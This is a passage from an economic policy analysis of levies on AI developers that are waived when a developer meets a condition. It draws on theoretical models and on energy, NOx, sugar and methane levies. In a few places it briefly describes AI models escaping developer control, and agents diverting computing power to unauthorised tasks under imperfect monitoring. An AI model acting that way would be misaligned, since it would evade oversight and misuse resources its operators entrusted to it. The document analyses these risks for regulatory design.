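| Saving from care | $255 million | $85 million |

In general, the saving is the levy multiplied by the gap between the two pass rates. If care costs $150 million a quarter, a profit-maximising developer will take care only under the better test.

The pass rates also determine the right size of the levy. Suppose care would halve a 0.1% yearly chance of the $1 trillion accident, preventing $125 million of expected harm each quarter. Under the Pigouvian rule, taking care should save the developer the same amount. If the pass rates of careful and careless developers differ by 60 percentage points, the levy should be about $208 million, or 1.2% of revenue. If they differ by 20 points, it should be $625 million, or 3.7%. The 2.5% levy would therefore reward care too much under the better test and too little under the worse one.

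A government could compensate for a poor test by raising the levy, but careful developers would pay for the test's errors. In this example, one in ten careful developers fails, so with a levy of $625 million each would expect to lose $62.5 million a quarter to mistaken failures, three times as much as with the smaller levy and the better test. If careful and careless developers were equally likely to fail, whether a developer paid would not depend on how careful it was, however high the levy.

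Allowing retakes also weakens the incentive. If a careless developer has a 30% chance of passing each independent attempt and the law allows three attempts, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once. A careful developer would almost always pass. The gap between their chances of passing shrinks from 60 percentage points to 34, and the saving from care falls from $255 million to about $145 million.

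### A tax that the government only threatens

A government can also hold a levy in reserve and impose it only if companies fail to improve by themselves. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled voluntary agreements in which a polluter and a regulator bargain over how much to clean up, knowing that legislation may impose mandatory controls if the talks fail. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, replaced the bargaining with a fixed target and the threat of legislation with the threat of a tax, so their model is closer to a conditional levy.

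Segerson and Wu model farmers who pollute a shared body of water. The regulator can measure pollution in the water but not the runoff from each farm. It sets a target for the water. If the farmers meet it, they owe nothing and face the same offer in the next period. If they miss it, the regulator pays to study the farms and then permanently taxes each farmer on all pollution above a cutoff. Segerson and Wu show that the threat of this tax alone can lead the farmers to meet the target at the lowest total cost, so the government never collects it. The threat of losing a subsidy would work the same way.

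If the cutoff equals the target, a farmer can ignore the first deadline, save a period's clean-up costs, comply once the tax arrives and owe nothing. A developer could similarly release an untested model, sell it for a year and pass the test the year after. Suppose meeting the condition costs $100 million a year and the developer discounts future costs at 10%. To make the delay unprofitable, the government would have to charge a late complier more than $10 million extra every year from then on. It could instead apply the levy retroactively to the untested year. In Segerson and Wu's model, a retroactive tax can also rule out outcomes in which every farmer in a group misses the target or some leave the clean-up to others.

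Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this free riding with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units and earns $100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and threatens a tax of $4 a unit, which would leave each firm with $64. If both firms voluntarily cut to 8 units, each earns $96. If only one firm cuts, it must go down to 6 units and earns $84, while the other still earns $100. The first firm prefers $84 to the $64 it would earn under the tax, so it makes all the cuts and the industry meets the target. Together the firms earn $184, compared with $192 if they had shared the cuts. If the regulator lowers the target to 12 units, a firm that acts alone earns $36, the same as under the tax for that target, and both firms may do nothing.

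One argument against a levy that depends on the whole industry's record, such as the yearly number of serious AI incidents, is that either the most careful developer would do the work of improving that record or nobody would. A levy based on each developer's own test results avoids this problem but requires a certifier that can examine each company separately.

Segerson and Wu assume that the threat is credible. Companies may doubt it, because they can lobby against the tax. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models such a contest between environmental and industry lobbies and still finds that the resulting agreements improve welfare, though the threat in that model is a limit on pollution, not a tax. For AI, the weak progress of tax bills in Congress and the postponement of the methane charge suggest that developers would give little weight to a threatened levy.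 They would take one already in force more seriously.

### When developers are more optimistic than the regulator

The models so far have assumed that the developer and the regulator agree on how dangerous the technology is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles study what happens when they disagree. Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first, the developer can release its AI to everyone or run a beta test, releasing it to a limited number of users to learn about its effects. In the second, it can expand the release or withdraw the product. Every user imposes some harm on the rest of the population, and the developer expects less of this harm than the regulator does.

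Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that charging a developer for harm after it happens works only when the developer and the regulator share the same beliefs about the harm. Suppose a product is worth $100 to each user and the developer can charge that price. The regulator expects each user's access to do $150 of harm to others, so it opposes release. The developer expects only $60 of harm, so it expects to keep $40 per user after paying the charge, and it releases the product. The charge may turn out to be $150, but by then the harm has happened. If both had expected $150 of harm, the same charge would have prevented the release.

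The regulator could instead charge its own estimate of the harm in advance. A $150 charge on a $100 product stops the release whatever the developer believes. If the developer bears none of the harm itself, the regulator can get this decision right without knowing the developer's beliefs.

The problem arises earlier, when the developer chooses how many people to include in the beta test. Each test user costs the developer $50 after the charge, which equals the net cost to society. But the optimistic developer thinks the test will probably end in approval, so it overvalues the information and tests on more people than the regulator would choose, each of whom adds to the harm.

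The excess can be large. In the model, the chance of learning something rises with the size of the test, but at a declining rate. Suppose it rises with the square root of the number of users. If the regulator would test on 10,000 people, a developer that sees twice as much benefit per dollar of cost as the regulator does would test on 40,000, which would only double the chance of learning something.

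A higher charge per test user could correct this, but it would have to rise with the developer's optimism. The regulator cannot observe optimism, and if it asked, every developer would claim to be pessimistic to get the lower rate. If the regulator must use a single rate, the best it can do is set it to suit the average developer. The most optimistic companies would then still test on too many people, and others on too few.

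Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage approval process instead. The regulator first permits a full release or limits the beta test to a set number of users. After seeing the results, it approves the product or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs for the limit to work, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator. Each one wants a test at least as large as the limit allows, so each chooses the maximum size. Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real case of a developer holding back a product to learn about its risks.

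This result still holds when developers have limited assets, but taxes then become even less effective. In a model where a tax cannot exceed the developer's revenue for the period, a charge for realised harm fails even if both sides agree on the risk. A charge for expected harm still leads to the right decision on final release, but it fails in the testing stage, because once the tax takes all the revenue from a test, adding more users costs the developer little or nothing.

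These findings do not rule out a conditional levy, because the taxes that fail charge a fixed rate per user. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues show that another kind of tax works as well as approval. This tax is a conditional levy set so high that no developer would choose to pay it. The developer pays nothing if it follows the efficient plan and loses all its revenue if it does anything else. In the testing stage, the tax also takes what the developer hopes to gain from the information.

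The equivalence does not hold at ordinary rates. A 2.5% levy on the $100 product is $2.50, which would not deter a developer that expects to keep $40 or more. A levy high enough to stop every optimistic developer would work like a ban, and a court might then treat it as a penalty. A low levy can still give a developer a reason to take precautions that cost less than the levy, but it cannot be relied on to keep a dangerous model off the market.

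The case for approval also depends on several assumptions:

- **The regulator is right.** The authors judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's lower estimate is correct, the approval process blocks a useful product. They accept that charging for realised harm does well when developers know much more about the risk and disagreement is limited.
- **There is only one developer.** It loses some sales by waiting, but no rival can overtake it. With competitors, each would have more reason to release early, and a regulator would have to test several products at once.
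- **The developer can withdraw the product.** This is true of a model that runs on the company's own computers, but not of one that anybody can download and copy. The authors treat an irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator then approves or forbids the product on what it already knows, and beta testing has no role.
- **The harm comes from users.** A model that escapes its developer's control during training would do its damage before the first stage of approval began.

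The second and fourth assumptions make approval look easier than it would be in practice, but relaxing them doesn't strengthen the case for a low levy. A developer that fears losing its lead is even more likely to pay and release, and a levy on sales doesn't apply to a model that is still in training. Doubts about the first assumption do favour a levy, because a mistaken levy sets back a harmless developer less than a mistaken ban.

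### Taxing each use of AI separately

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, are more favourable to taxes. In their model, a powerful new technology can spread through every sector of the economy but may cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to stop using it. The best policy is to adopt it slowly, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, because each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

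Firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that corrects this in a given sector is:

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not go back. The difference δ − γ is the damage that falls on others, Q is the quality of the technology, ρ is the discount rate and g is the technology's growth rate.

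Most of these quantities are guesses for AI, and the tax is very sensitive to some of them. In their illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the probability of disaster at 20%, its expected arrival at 20 years, the chance of being stuck at one half and the discount rate at 4%. For a sector where a disaster would do yearly damage worth four times the sector's output, half of it to the firms themselves, the formula gives a tax of about 71% of output if the technology grows by 2.6% a year. The tax rises to 500% if growth is 3.8%. Both growth rates come from their paper and are well within the range of published forecasts for AI.

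Surprisingly, the tax in the model is higher for a more productive technology, because such a technology does more damage when it goes wrong and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. With the same illustrative values, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

A single tax rate for all sectors works less well. It delays adoption everywhere, but the firms that hold back longest are those with the most to lose themselves, which may not be those that could do the most harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. They show that banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe is better than doing nothing, and that combining a ban with a general tax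 is better than using either alone. A levy on a developer's total revenue has the same weakness as a single rate, because it takes the same percentage of revenue from a homework helper as from a tool for running a power grid.

Taxes do better in Acemoglu and Lensman's model than in that of Guerreiro and colleagues, mainly because firms and the regulator agree on the odds of a disaster. The models also differ in how people learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, knowledge arrives with time, however few sectors use the technology, so there is no need for a test that puts people at risk. They acknowledge that early use might in reality teach society how to use AI safely, or might itself increase the danger. The approval process works better if small trials produce most of the useful knowledge, but a tax that varies by sector could achieve much of what is needed if the main aim is to slow adoption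 while evidence builds up.

### Whether the first developer should pay more

A carbon tax can charge every tonne at the same rate because each tonne does about the same damage. The risk that each AI developer adds may be less uniform. The first company to build a model that can design a new virus creates a new danger, while the fifth adds much less. A flat rate would then charge the first company too little and the later ones too much.

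The objection holds for only part of the risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the continuing danger of having a model in use. A developer behind the leader adds little to the first danger but much to the second, because its model can also escape control or help a criminal. In the baseline, Gan assumes that the two dangers contribute equally.

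Suppose the total expected harm is $1 billion a year, half from new capabilities and half from use. Three developers have equal sales, and only one, the leader, is pushing the frontier forward. The leader should pay the full $500 million for new capabilities and a third of the $500 million for use, or about $667 million. Each follower should pay about $167 million. A flat levy would charge each developer about $333 million, which is half of what the leader should pay and twice what each follower should.

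A conditional levy could reflect this by setting a higher rate, or a harder test, for any model that clearly exceeds those already on sale. These models add the most danger, but the test is also most likely to be wrong about them because the certifier has the least experience with them. Because the threshold would move as new models went on sale, developers might understate what a model can do to be classed as followers. Each would also have a reason to let a rival release first if the lower levy was worth more than the lead.

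### Whether a levy on compute would do more harm than good

The economist Brian Albrecht argues against compute taxes in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). Taxing compute raises the cost of everything that uses it, including drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. A standard result in public finance, from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, is that governments should tax final consumption rather than such inputs. Data centres are also capital, and another well-known result is that taxing capital discourages investment and eventually lowers wages.

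Albrecht accepts the Pigouvian rule but doubts that it supports a tax. Companies that train models may teach others how to do it, and cheaper computing helps inventors who have no connection to the chip makers. If these benefits to others exceed the harms, the right tax is negative, meaning a subsidy. He doesn't recommend one, because he distrusts arguments from externalities for subsidies as well as taxes. He also objects on practical grounds that lawmakers would struggle to define taxable compute without either leaving loopholes or taxing every device with a processor, and that data centres could move to Canada or the Gulf states.

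The results about inputs and capital apply to taxes meant to raise revenue. They do not rule out a charge that corrects a harm. A tax on leaded petrol, for example, can be sensible even though lorries use petrol to deliver food. A conditional levy is also easier to defend than the tax Albrecht describes, because developers that meet the condition owe nothing. Their customers would bear only part of the cost of meeting it, and most of the spillovers he mentions would remain. His practical objections are harder to answer. A levy on revenue would avoid having to define compute, but it would still need a definition of AI sales.

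Economic models also give some reason to think that markets can build too much AI capacity. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies that give computing power to AI agents, which use some of it for unauthorised tasks. The more computing power the agents divert, the greater the chance of an economy-wide loss. Each company ignores its own small contribution to that chance. In the paper's one-sector model, a small coordinated cut in capacity can therefore make people better off.

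The result can reverse when there are two sectors. Pinter gives the example of software and consumer devices, which people buy together. More AI capacity in the device sector makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. Useful work on software then pays better, so agents there divert less, and total diversion can fall. In his numerical example, a small charge on capacity in one sector raises welfare, while a charge on the other lowers it. This supports Albrecht's warning that a general tax on compute could do harm, though the finding depends on an artificial economy and on how easily people can substitute one product for the other.

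Pinter's analysis also shows that if all companies spend more on checking their agents' work and keep the same capacity, wages rise and useful work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the gain. But a small coordinated shift of money from capacity to checking can reduce the risk without reducing useful output. A compute levy that companies could avoid by spending more on checking would encourage that shift, whereas an unconditional tax would only make capacity more expensive.

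## Field studies of levies waived for meeting a target

Several governments already waive or cut levies on energy, air pollution and sugar for companies that meet a condition, and researchers have measured how some of those companies responded. The results depend heavily on the condition. British soft drinks makers quickly cut sugar to get below a fixed threshold. British factories with a discount on their energy tax saved less electricity than factories that paid in full, probably because the targets they had negotiated were too easy.

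| Scheme | What a company can escape | Condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Levy, from 2001 | 80% of a tax that added about 15% to energy bills | An energy or carbon target negotiated with the government | Environment department |
| Norwegian NOx tax, from 2007 | All of a tax of NOK 26.94 per kilogram (2026 rate) | Joining an industry agreement with a shared emissions ceiling | Norwegian Environment Agency |
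| Swedish electricity tax, from 2005 | All of a tax of SEK 0.005 per kilowatt-hour | Certified energy management and quick-payback savings | Private certifiers and the Swedish Energy Agency |
| German electricity tax, 2013 to 2023 | Up to 90% of part of the tax | Certified energy management and an industry-wide target | Private certifiers and a research institute |
| UK soft drinks levy, from 2018 | 18p or 24p per litre (2018 rates) | Less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml | Tax authority |
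| US methane charge, due in 2034 | $1,500 per tonne above a limit | Compliance with federal methane rules | Environmental Protection Agency |

### The UK Climate Change Levy

The Climate Change Levy is a tax on the electricity, gas and coal that businesses use. Plants in energy-intensive industries could reduce it by joining a Climate Change Agreement, which set a target for their energy use or carbon emissions. Each industry's trade association negotiated an overall target with the government, and plants or groups of plants then took on their own targets. The government reviewed progress every two years and decided who kept the discount.

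Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, compared plants that paid the full levy with plants that had the discount, using data up to 2004. Plants chose whether to join the discount scheme, and those that already expected to use less energy had more reason to sign up, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers therefore relied on the eligibility rules, which admitted only plants with certain polluting processes. For example, a factory that made glass containers could join, but one that recycled them could not, although both used a lot of energy.

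They found that paying the full levy, rather than having the discount and a target, cut a plant's electricity use by 22.6% and its energy costs as a share of output by about 18%. They found no significant effect on jobs, revenue or plant closures, although the government had introduced the discount to protect industry from foreign competition. A study for the government estimated that the discount reduced tax revenue by £366 million a year.

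The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for electricity runs from about 1% to 44%, and a more cautious calculation, which compares eligible plants with ineligible ones, gives a difference of 6.9%. The estimated effect on carbon emissions was 8.4% and not statistically significant. The study has no group of plants without any levy, so it cannot show how much the discounted plants did because of their targets. It does show that the discount and the target together achieved less than the full levy alone.

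For example, suppose a plant spends £1 million a year on energy before tax. The full levy adds £150,000, but the discounted levy adds only £30,000. A new motor system would cut energy use by 10% and cost £110,000 a year. It would save the fully taxed plant £115,000, so the plant would buy it. It would save the discounted plant only £103,000, so that plant would buy it only if it needed the motors to meet its target. If the plant would have met its target anyway, the waiver removes most of the tax without giving the plant any new reason to save energy.

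Martin and colleagues give several reasons to think the targets were this soft:

- On average, the targets required energy efficiency to improve by 11% between 2000 and 2010. The government expected an improvement of 4.8% without them, but other forecasts put it at 9.5% or even 11.5%.
- By 2002, the industries had reported almost twice the carbon savings required by 2010. A collapse in steel production accounted for much of this.
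- Industries could choose the year from which they measured progress. More than two thirds chose a year before 2000, so savings they had already made counted towards the target.
- A plant that missed its own target kept the discount if its industry as a whole had met its target. About 250 plants or groups of plants benefited from this in 2004.
- Plants could also have their targets adjusted afterwards, for example because output had fallen, or buy cheap emission allowances to cover a shortfall.

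Not everyone agrees that the agreements were weak. Ekins and Etheridge concluded in 2006 that the whole package had saved more carbon than a levy without discounts would have, because measuring energy use made managers notice cheap ways to save it. But they relied on official savings figures, which depend on the government's low forecast of how much industry would have saved anyway. The comparison by Martin and colleagues deserves more weight because it needs no such forecast.

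An AI levy could go wrong in the same way. If developers helped choose the safety benchmark and the starting date, they could claim credit for improvements they had already made. A developer would also know far more than the government about how hard a proposed target would be to meet, as the British plant operators did.

### Norway's NOx Fund

Norway taxes nitrogen oxides (NOx), polluting gases from ship engines, gas turbines and other machinery that burns fuel. The tax started at NOK 15 per kilogram in 2007 and is NOK 26.94 in 2026, according to *NOx tax*, a page from Skatteetaten, the Norwegian tax authority. A company is exempt if it joins an agreement between the government and 15 business organisations. Members instead pay a smaller sum per kilogram into an industry fund, which gives grants for equipment that reduces emissions.

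The scheme's condition changed in 2018. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *NOx tax exemption for 2018–2025* (2018), a decision by the body that enforces European market rules in Norway, explains that the agreement for 2011 to 2017 counted only reductions from specific technical measures. An industry could meet that target even if growing production raised its total emissions. Since 2018, members have had to keep their total emissions below a ceiling for each two-year period. The ceiling for 2026 and 2027 is 161,000 tonnes, or 80,500 tonnes a year.

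A ferry company that emits 100 tonnes a year would have owed NOK 1.5 million at the 2007 tax rate. When the fund opened in 2008, it charged most members NOK 4 per kilogram, so the company could pay NOK 400,000 instead. In 2026 the tax on the same emissions would be about NOK 2.7 million. The fund has also raised its rates, but if it charged NOK 10 per kilogram, the company would pay NOK 1 million and save NOK 1.7 million as a member.

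Membership also makes each kilogram cheaper to emit, which on its own would weaken the incentive to cut emissions. The grants are meant to make up for this. Suppose the ferry company could halve its emissions with equipment costing NOK 8 million. Under the tax, it would save about NOK 1.35 million a year and recover its money in almost six years. As a member with a grant for 70% of the cost, it would pay NOK 2.4 million, save NOK 500,000 a year in contributions, and recover its money in just under five years.

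Members also have to look for such projects. Under the agreement that companies sign (employers' organisation NHO, 2017), a measure is cost-effective if three years of saved NOx tax would cover what the company has to pay after the grant. The calculation uses the full tax rate, although members don't pay the tax. In the example, three years of tax savings come to about NOK 4 million, so the equipment is cost-effective only with the grant. Guidance from NHO (2020) requires members to list the measures that are technically possible and to give a factual reason for each cost-effective measure they don't carry out.

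If members together exceed the ceiling, they all owe part of the tax. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Prolongation of the temporary NOx tax exemption* (2024) gives the formula:

fee = 15 × X × Y

Here X is the percentage by which emissions exceed the ceiling and Y is the tax rate. If emissions are 4% too high, every member owes 60% of the normal tax for both years. The ferry company would owe about NOK 1.6 million a year on top of its contributions. Until 2025, members owed nothing unless the excess was more than 3%, but in the final period any excess triggers the fee.

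This penalty gives the members as a group a strong reason to stay below the ceiling, but it gives a single company little reason to cut its own emissions. If the ferry company cut its emissions by 50 tonnes, the total would fall by about 0.06% of the yearly ceiling. The contributions, the grants and the duty to explain refusals therefore probably influence its decisions more than the threat of the fee does.

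### What the fund can take credit for

NOx emissions from businesses subject to the tax fell from about 160,000 tonnes in 2007 to about 90,000 tonnes in 2022, according to Grieg, Bruvoll and colleagues' 2024 evaluation for Norway's environment ministry, *Evaluering av fritak for betaling av avgift på utslipp av NOX*. They attribute much of the fall to the agreements. This is plausible, since the fund paid for equipment shown to reduce emissions. But nearly every company that could join did, so there is no comparable group outside the scheme.

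Emissions also fell where the tax did not apply. Finansdepartementet's *Avvikle eller videreføre avgift på NOX* (2026), a finance ministry consultation paper, shows that emissions fell by 48% in domestic shipping and 34% in oil and gas extraction in the ten years to 2024. Emissions from road traffic, which neither the tax nor the agreement covers, fell by 58%. Road traffic is a poor control group, because cars face their own emission standards and Norwegians have been switching to electric ones. But the comparison still shows that a large fall after 2007 does not prove that the fund caused it.

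The grant records offer somewhat better evidence. If the fund pays for a catalytic converter on a ship and an inspector measures emissions before and after, the reduction is real. But the records don't show whether the shipowner would have bought the converter anyway, perhaps a few years later. The three-year test suggests that many owners would not have, at least at the existing tax rate.

Grieg and colleagues compared the current agreement with a tax that has no exemptions. They judged that the agreement reduces emissions most but that the plain tax would reduce them at the lowest cost, and concluded that the plain tax would be the best alternative. They were unsure whether the agreements before 2018 had achieved more or less than a plain tax would have. Norway has never had such a tax, so this ranking rests on calculations and economic theory. They estimated that the exemption costs the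 government about NOK 2 billion a year in revenue.

Norway told the EFTA Surveillance Authority that a tax without exemptions would not cut emissions effectively unless the rate rose substantially, because equipment to cut emissions cost more than the tax it saved. The authority accepted this argument, but Norway was seeking approval for its own scheme. A higher tax might have worked as well, though it would have cost shipping and oil companies more and raised more revenue for the treasury.

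The fund could soon lose the tax that supports it. Norway's finance ministry, Finansdepartementet, asked in April 2026 whether to abolish the tax, perhaps from January 2028, because the country is well within its international limits. Norsk Industri, an industry association, replied that the government should keep the tax until 2030, provided the agreement continues for 2028 and 2029 (*Kvittering på innsendt svar på Høring om avvikling eller videreføring av NOx-avgiften*, 2026). Industries rarely defend taxes on themselves, but the association's members hardly pay this one, and without it companies would have little reason to keep paying into a fund that finances their equipment.

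The fund may be the most useful part of this model for AI. Developers could avoid a levy by paying a smaller sum into a joint fund for safety research and testing tools that all of them could use. This would suit work that no developer wants to pay for alone. It would be less useful for persuading a developer to delay a profitable model, since a grant can pay for equipment but would rarely make up for lost sales.

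### When a waiver counts as state aid

European law restricts subsidies that favour some companies over others, and a tax waiver can count as one. Under the agreement that extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, a measure is state aid if it uses public resources, gives certain companies an advantage, and threatens to distort competition and affect trade. EU law applies essentially the same test.

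The EFTA Surveillance Authority decided that the NOx exemption was state aid. The government was giving up tax revenue, which counts as using public resources. Anyone who owed the tax could join, but the authority decided that the exemption still favoured certain companies, because officials had some discretion over the terms of the agreement and only companies able to comply with the ceilings would benefit.

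State aid can still be lawful. For an environmental tax, each company must normally pay at least 20% of what it would otherwise owe, or commit to environmental goals that would achieve as much as paying that 20%. Norway used the second option to justify a full exemption. Such an agreement needs targets, deadlines, independent monitoring and effective penalties. The government must also show that it selects companies by objective criteria, that the full tax would substantially raise their costs, and that they could not pass it on to customers without a significant loss of sales.

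These rules cover environmental taxes, and there is no equivalent for AI safety. If a European country applied a similar rule to a 2% levy on a developer with €10 billion in revenue, the developer would have to pay at least €40 million of the €200 million levy or do an equivalent amount for safety. A published test that applied equally to every developer would be easier to defend than a target negotiated with each company, because it would leave officials less discretion. It would also be better for safety, given how the negotiated British targets turned out.

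State aid approval can also limit how long a waiver lasts. Norway's current approval expires at the end of 2027, and the government would need a new one to extend the exemption.

### Certificates instead of targets in Sweden and Germany

Sweden waived a small tax on electricity for energy-intensive companies that joined a five-year programme starting in 2005. Each company had to introduce an energy management system, a formal routine for measuring energy use, assigning responsibility and looking for savings. An accredited private body certified the system. The company also had to carry out any electricity-saving measures it found that would pay for themselves in less than three years. If it failed to comply, it could have to pay the tax after all.

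About 100 companies joined, and they reported savings of roughly 1,450 gigawatt-hours a year by the end of the first period. In a 2012 evaluation, Stenqvist and Nilsson estimated that the programme had caused between 689 and 1,015 gigawatt-hours of these savings, after allowing for those that companies would have made anyway. They had no control group, so they had to base that allowance on the companies' own reports and on assumptions, which weakens the estimate.

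The tax was too small to explain such savings. A mill that used 500 gigawatt-hours a year would have owed SEK 2.5 million, about 1% of its electricity bill at the time. More likely, the programme made managers look for savings that were already profitable. The same might happen in AI if developers are overlooking cheap precautions, such as better logging of what their agents do. It would not happen with precautions that make a developer lose its lead over a rival, because no audit would make those profitable.

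From 2013, large manufacturers in Germany could recover up to 90% of part of their electricity tax only if they had a certified energy management system, usually under the international standard ISO 50001. Smaller companies could qualify with a simpler audit. A factory using 10 gigawatt-hours a year owed about €154,000 at the reduced rate for manufacturers of €15.37 per megawatt-hour, so the refund could be worth far more than the certificate cost.

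Companies responded by getting certified. By 2016 Germany held about 9,000 of the world's roughly 20,000 ISO 50001 certificates. This is good evidence that a tax refund can spread a management standard quickly, but a certificate shows only that a company has a procedure for managing energy, not how much energy it saved.

The refund also depended on German manufacturing as a whole reducing its energy use per unit of output by about 1.3% a year. If industry fell slightly short, every company would get a smaller refund. The research institute RWI checked the figures, and industry regularly met the target. But energy use per unit of output can fall because production shifts from steel to software-controlled machinery, even if no factory becomes more efficient. The baseline also included 2009, when a recession left factories running below capacity and using more energy for each product. Industry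 could meet a target like this without anyone trying to save energy.

A related German waiver, which had almost no condition, exempted some plants from most of an electricity levy that funded renewable energy. Gerster and Lamp compared newly exempt plants with similar ones that still paid, and found that the exempt plants used more electricity without clear gains in sales or employment. Many of the newly exempt plants were small enough not to need a certificate, so the study provides little evidence on whether certification would have prevented the increase.

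Both certificate schemes have ended. Sweden wound its programme down after the EU tightened its rules on tax relief. Germany cut the electricity tax for all manufacturers to the European minimum from 2024, which made the refund unnecessary. It separately required large energy users to have a management system, which had been a condition of the refund.

The obvious counterpart for AI is ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A levy waived for companies certified to this standard would be easy to run, because private bodies already issue the certificates. But a certified company can still release a dangerous model, because the certificate only covers how the company organises its work.

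### The UK soft drinks levy

The British government announced its soft drinks levy in March 2016 and started collecting it in April 2018. Producers paid 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 ml, 18p on drinks with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing below 5 grams. A producer that sold a million litres a year of a drink with 10 grams would owe £240,000 a year. Cutting the sugar to 7.9 grams would save £60,000 of that, and cutting it to 4.9 grams would save the whole amount, so further cuts would save nothing more.

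Many producers changed their recipes before they owed anything. Irn-Bru's maker cut the drink's sugar from about 10 grams per 100 ml to less than 5. Coca-Cola kept the recipe of its best-known drink and paid the levy, which shows that a company may choose to pay if its product is valuable enough.

In a 2020 study, Peter Scarborough and colleagues measured the effect using data on thousands of products from supermarket websites. They projected the trend from before the announcement and compared it with what happened, using exempt drinks such as fruit juice as a control. By February 2019, the share of eligible drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar was about 34 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. This is the largest clear response to any of the levies in this section.

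The result counts every product equally, regardless of how much it sells. David Pell and colleagues studied what households bought. A year after the levy started, households were buying about as much soft drink as expected from the earlier trend, but it contained about 10% less sugar. Both studies assume that the earlier trend would have continued without the levy, although producers were also responding to growing public concern about sugar.

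Over the same period, the government ran a voluntary programme, without a levy, that asked food companies to cut the sugar in products such as biscuits and breakfast cereals by 20% by 2020. Public Health England reported that sugar in these foods fell by about 3% between 2015 and 2019, while sugar in drinks covered by the levy fell by 44%. This comparison exaggerates the levy's effect, because sugar is easier to replace with sweetener in a drink than in a biscuit. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the levy had a real effect.

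The levy clearly reduced sugar in drinks, but its effect on health, the reason for introducing it, is much less certain. Nina Rogers and colleagues found in 2023 that obesity among girls aged 10 and 11 was about 8% lower than expected from the earlier trend, but they found no such change among boys of that age or among younger children. The study had no control group, and many other things affect children's weight. The effect of an AI levy on harm could be even less certain, because the link between a test score and a catastrophe is far less well understood than the link between sugar and weight.

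The levy also raised much less than planned, because so many producers avoided it. The government first expected about £520 million a year and collected about £240 million in the first year. Rates have been rising since April 2025, and from 2028 the government plans to lower the sugar threshold to 4.5 grams and include milk-based drinks. The lower threshold gives producers that stopped at 4.9 grams a new reason to cut sugar further, which a permanent threshold would not.

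### The US methane charge

No company has paid the methane charge of 2022, the closest American precedent for an AI levy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Inflation Reduction Act Methane Emissions Charge* (2026), a production site would pay if its methane emissions exceeded 0.2% of the gas it sold, but a company could offset a site above its limit with another below it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that about 364 of 2,112 facilities would owe the charge under these rules.

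The EPA expected the charge to raise about $525 million a year from 2024 to 2027 and to prevent methane emissions equivalent to 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035. It expected almost all of the emissions reduction to come from repairs and better equipment, and hardly any from lower production. The EPA made this forecast before the charge was due, so it is not evidence that the charge worked.

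The law also made the condition harder to weaken. Companies that followed federal methane rules would be exempt only if those rules cut emissions at least as much as a version the EPA had proposed in 2021. A later government therefore couldn't exempt everyone by adopting lax rules, at least if the EPA made the comparison honestly. A law creating an AI levy could likewise specify how demanding the safety test must remain.

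In early 2025, Congress overturned the EPA's regulation for collecting the charge, and a few months later it postponed the charge to 2034. The law that created the charge still exists, although NPR's *Trump says he's ending restrictions on climate-warming methane from oil drilling* (2026) says that Congress repealed the charge. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is unclear how the EPA could collect the charge, because the agency may not issue a regulation substantially the same as the one Congress overturned. The EPA has also proposed suspending, until 2034, the emissions reports on which the charge depends.

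The EPA also proposed loosening the rules behind the exemption on 27 October 2026, according to its *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2026), and held public hearings in November. If the weaker rules no longer match the 2021 proposal, companies that follow them could lose the exemption and owe the charge in 2034. Few companies are likely to plan for that, since Congress could postpone or repeal the charge again before then.

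These reversals favoured companies that had waited. A facility that emitted 1,000 tonnes above its limit each year would have owed $3.6 million for 2024 to 2026. Under the original law, an owner who spent $2 million on repairs to avoid that bill would have saved $1.6 million. After the postponement, that owner was $2 million worse off than one who did nothing, apart from the value of any gas the repairs saved.

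But companies can sometimes rely on a levy to last. The British energy levy has been in place since 2001 and the Norwegian tax since 2007, and the soft drinks levy has survived several changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. The methane charge passed with no Republican votes and was postponed once Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency. An AI levy passed by only one party would face a similar risk, and support from both parties would make it more likely to last.

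### What the stronger schemes have in common

The soft drinks levy has the best evidence behind it, and three of its features explain much of its success. Sugar is cheap to measure, each producer's bill depended on its own drinks, and the threshold was the same for everyone. A producer could not negotiate an easier threshold or rely on its competitors to meet the target. Most of the British energy agreements lacked a common threshold, and the German industry-wide target did not tie each company's bill to its own performance.

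Producers also had an affordable way to comply. Sweeteners were already available, and the two years between the announcement and the first payment gave producers time to switch. Similarly, Norwegian shipowners could buy catalytic converters and Swedish mills could replace old pumps. Where equipment was expensive, Norway added grants to the waiver. None of these schemes shows that a levy can make companies invent a new way to comply.

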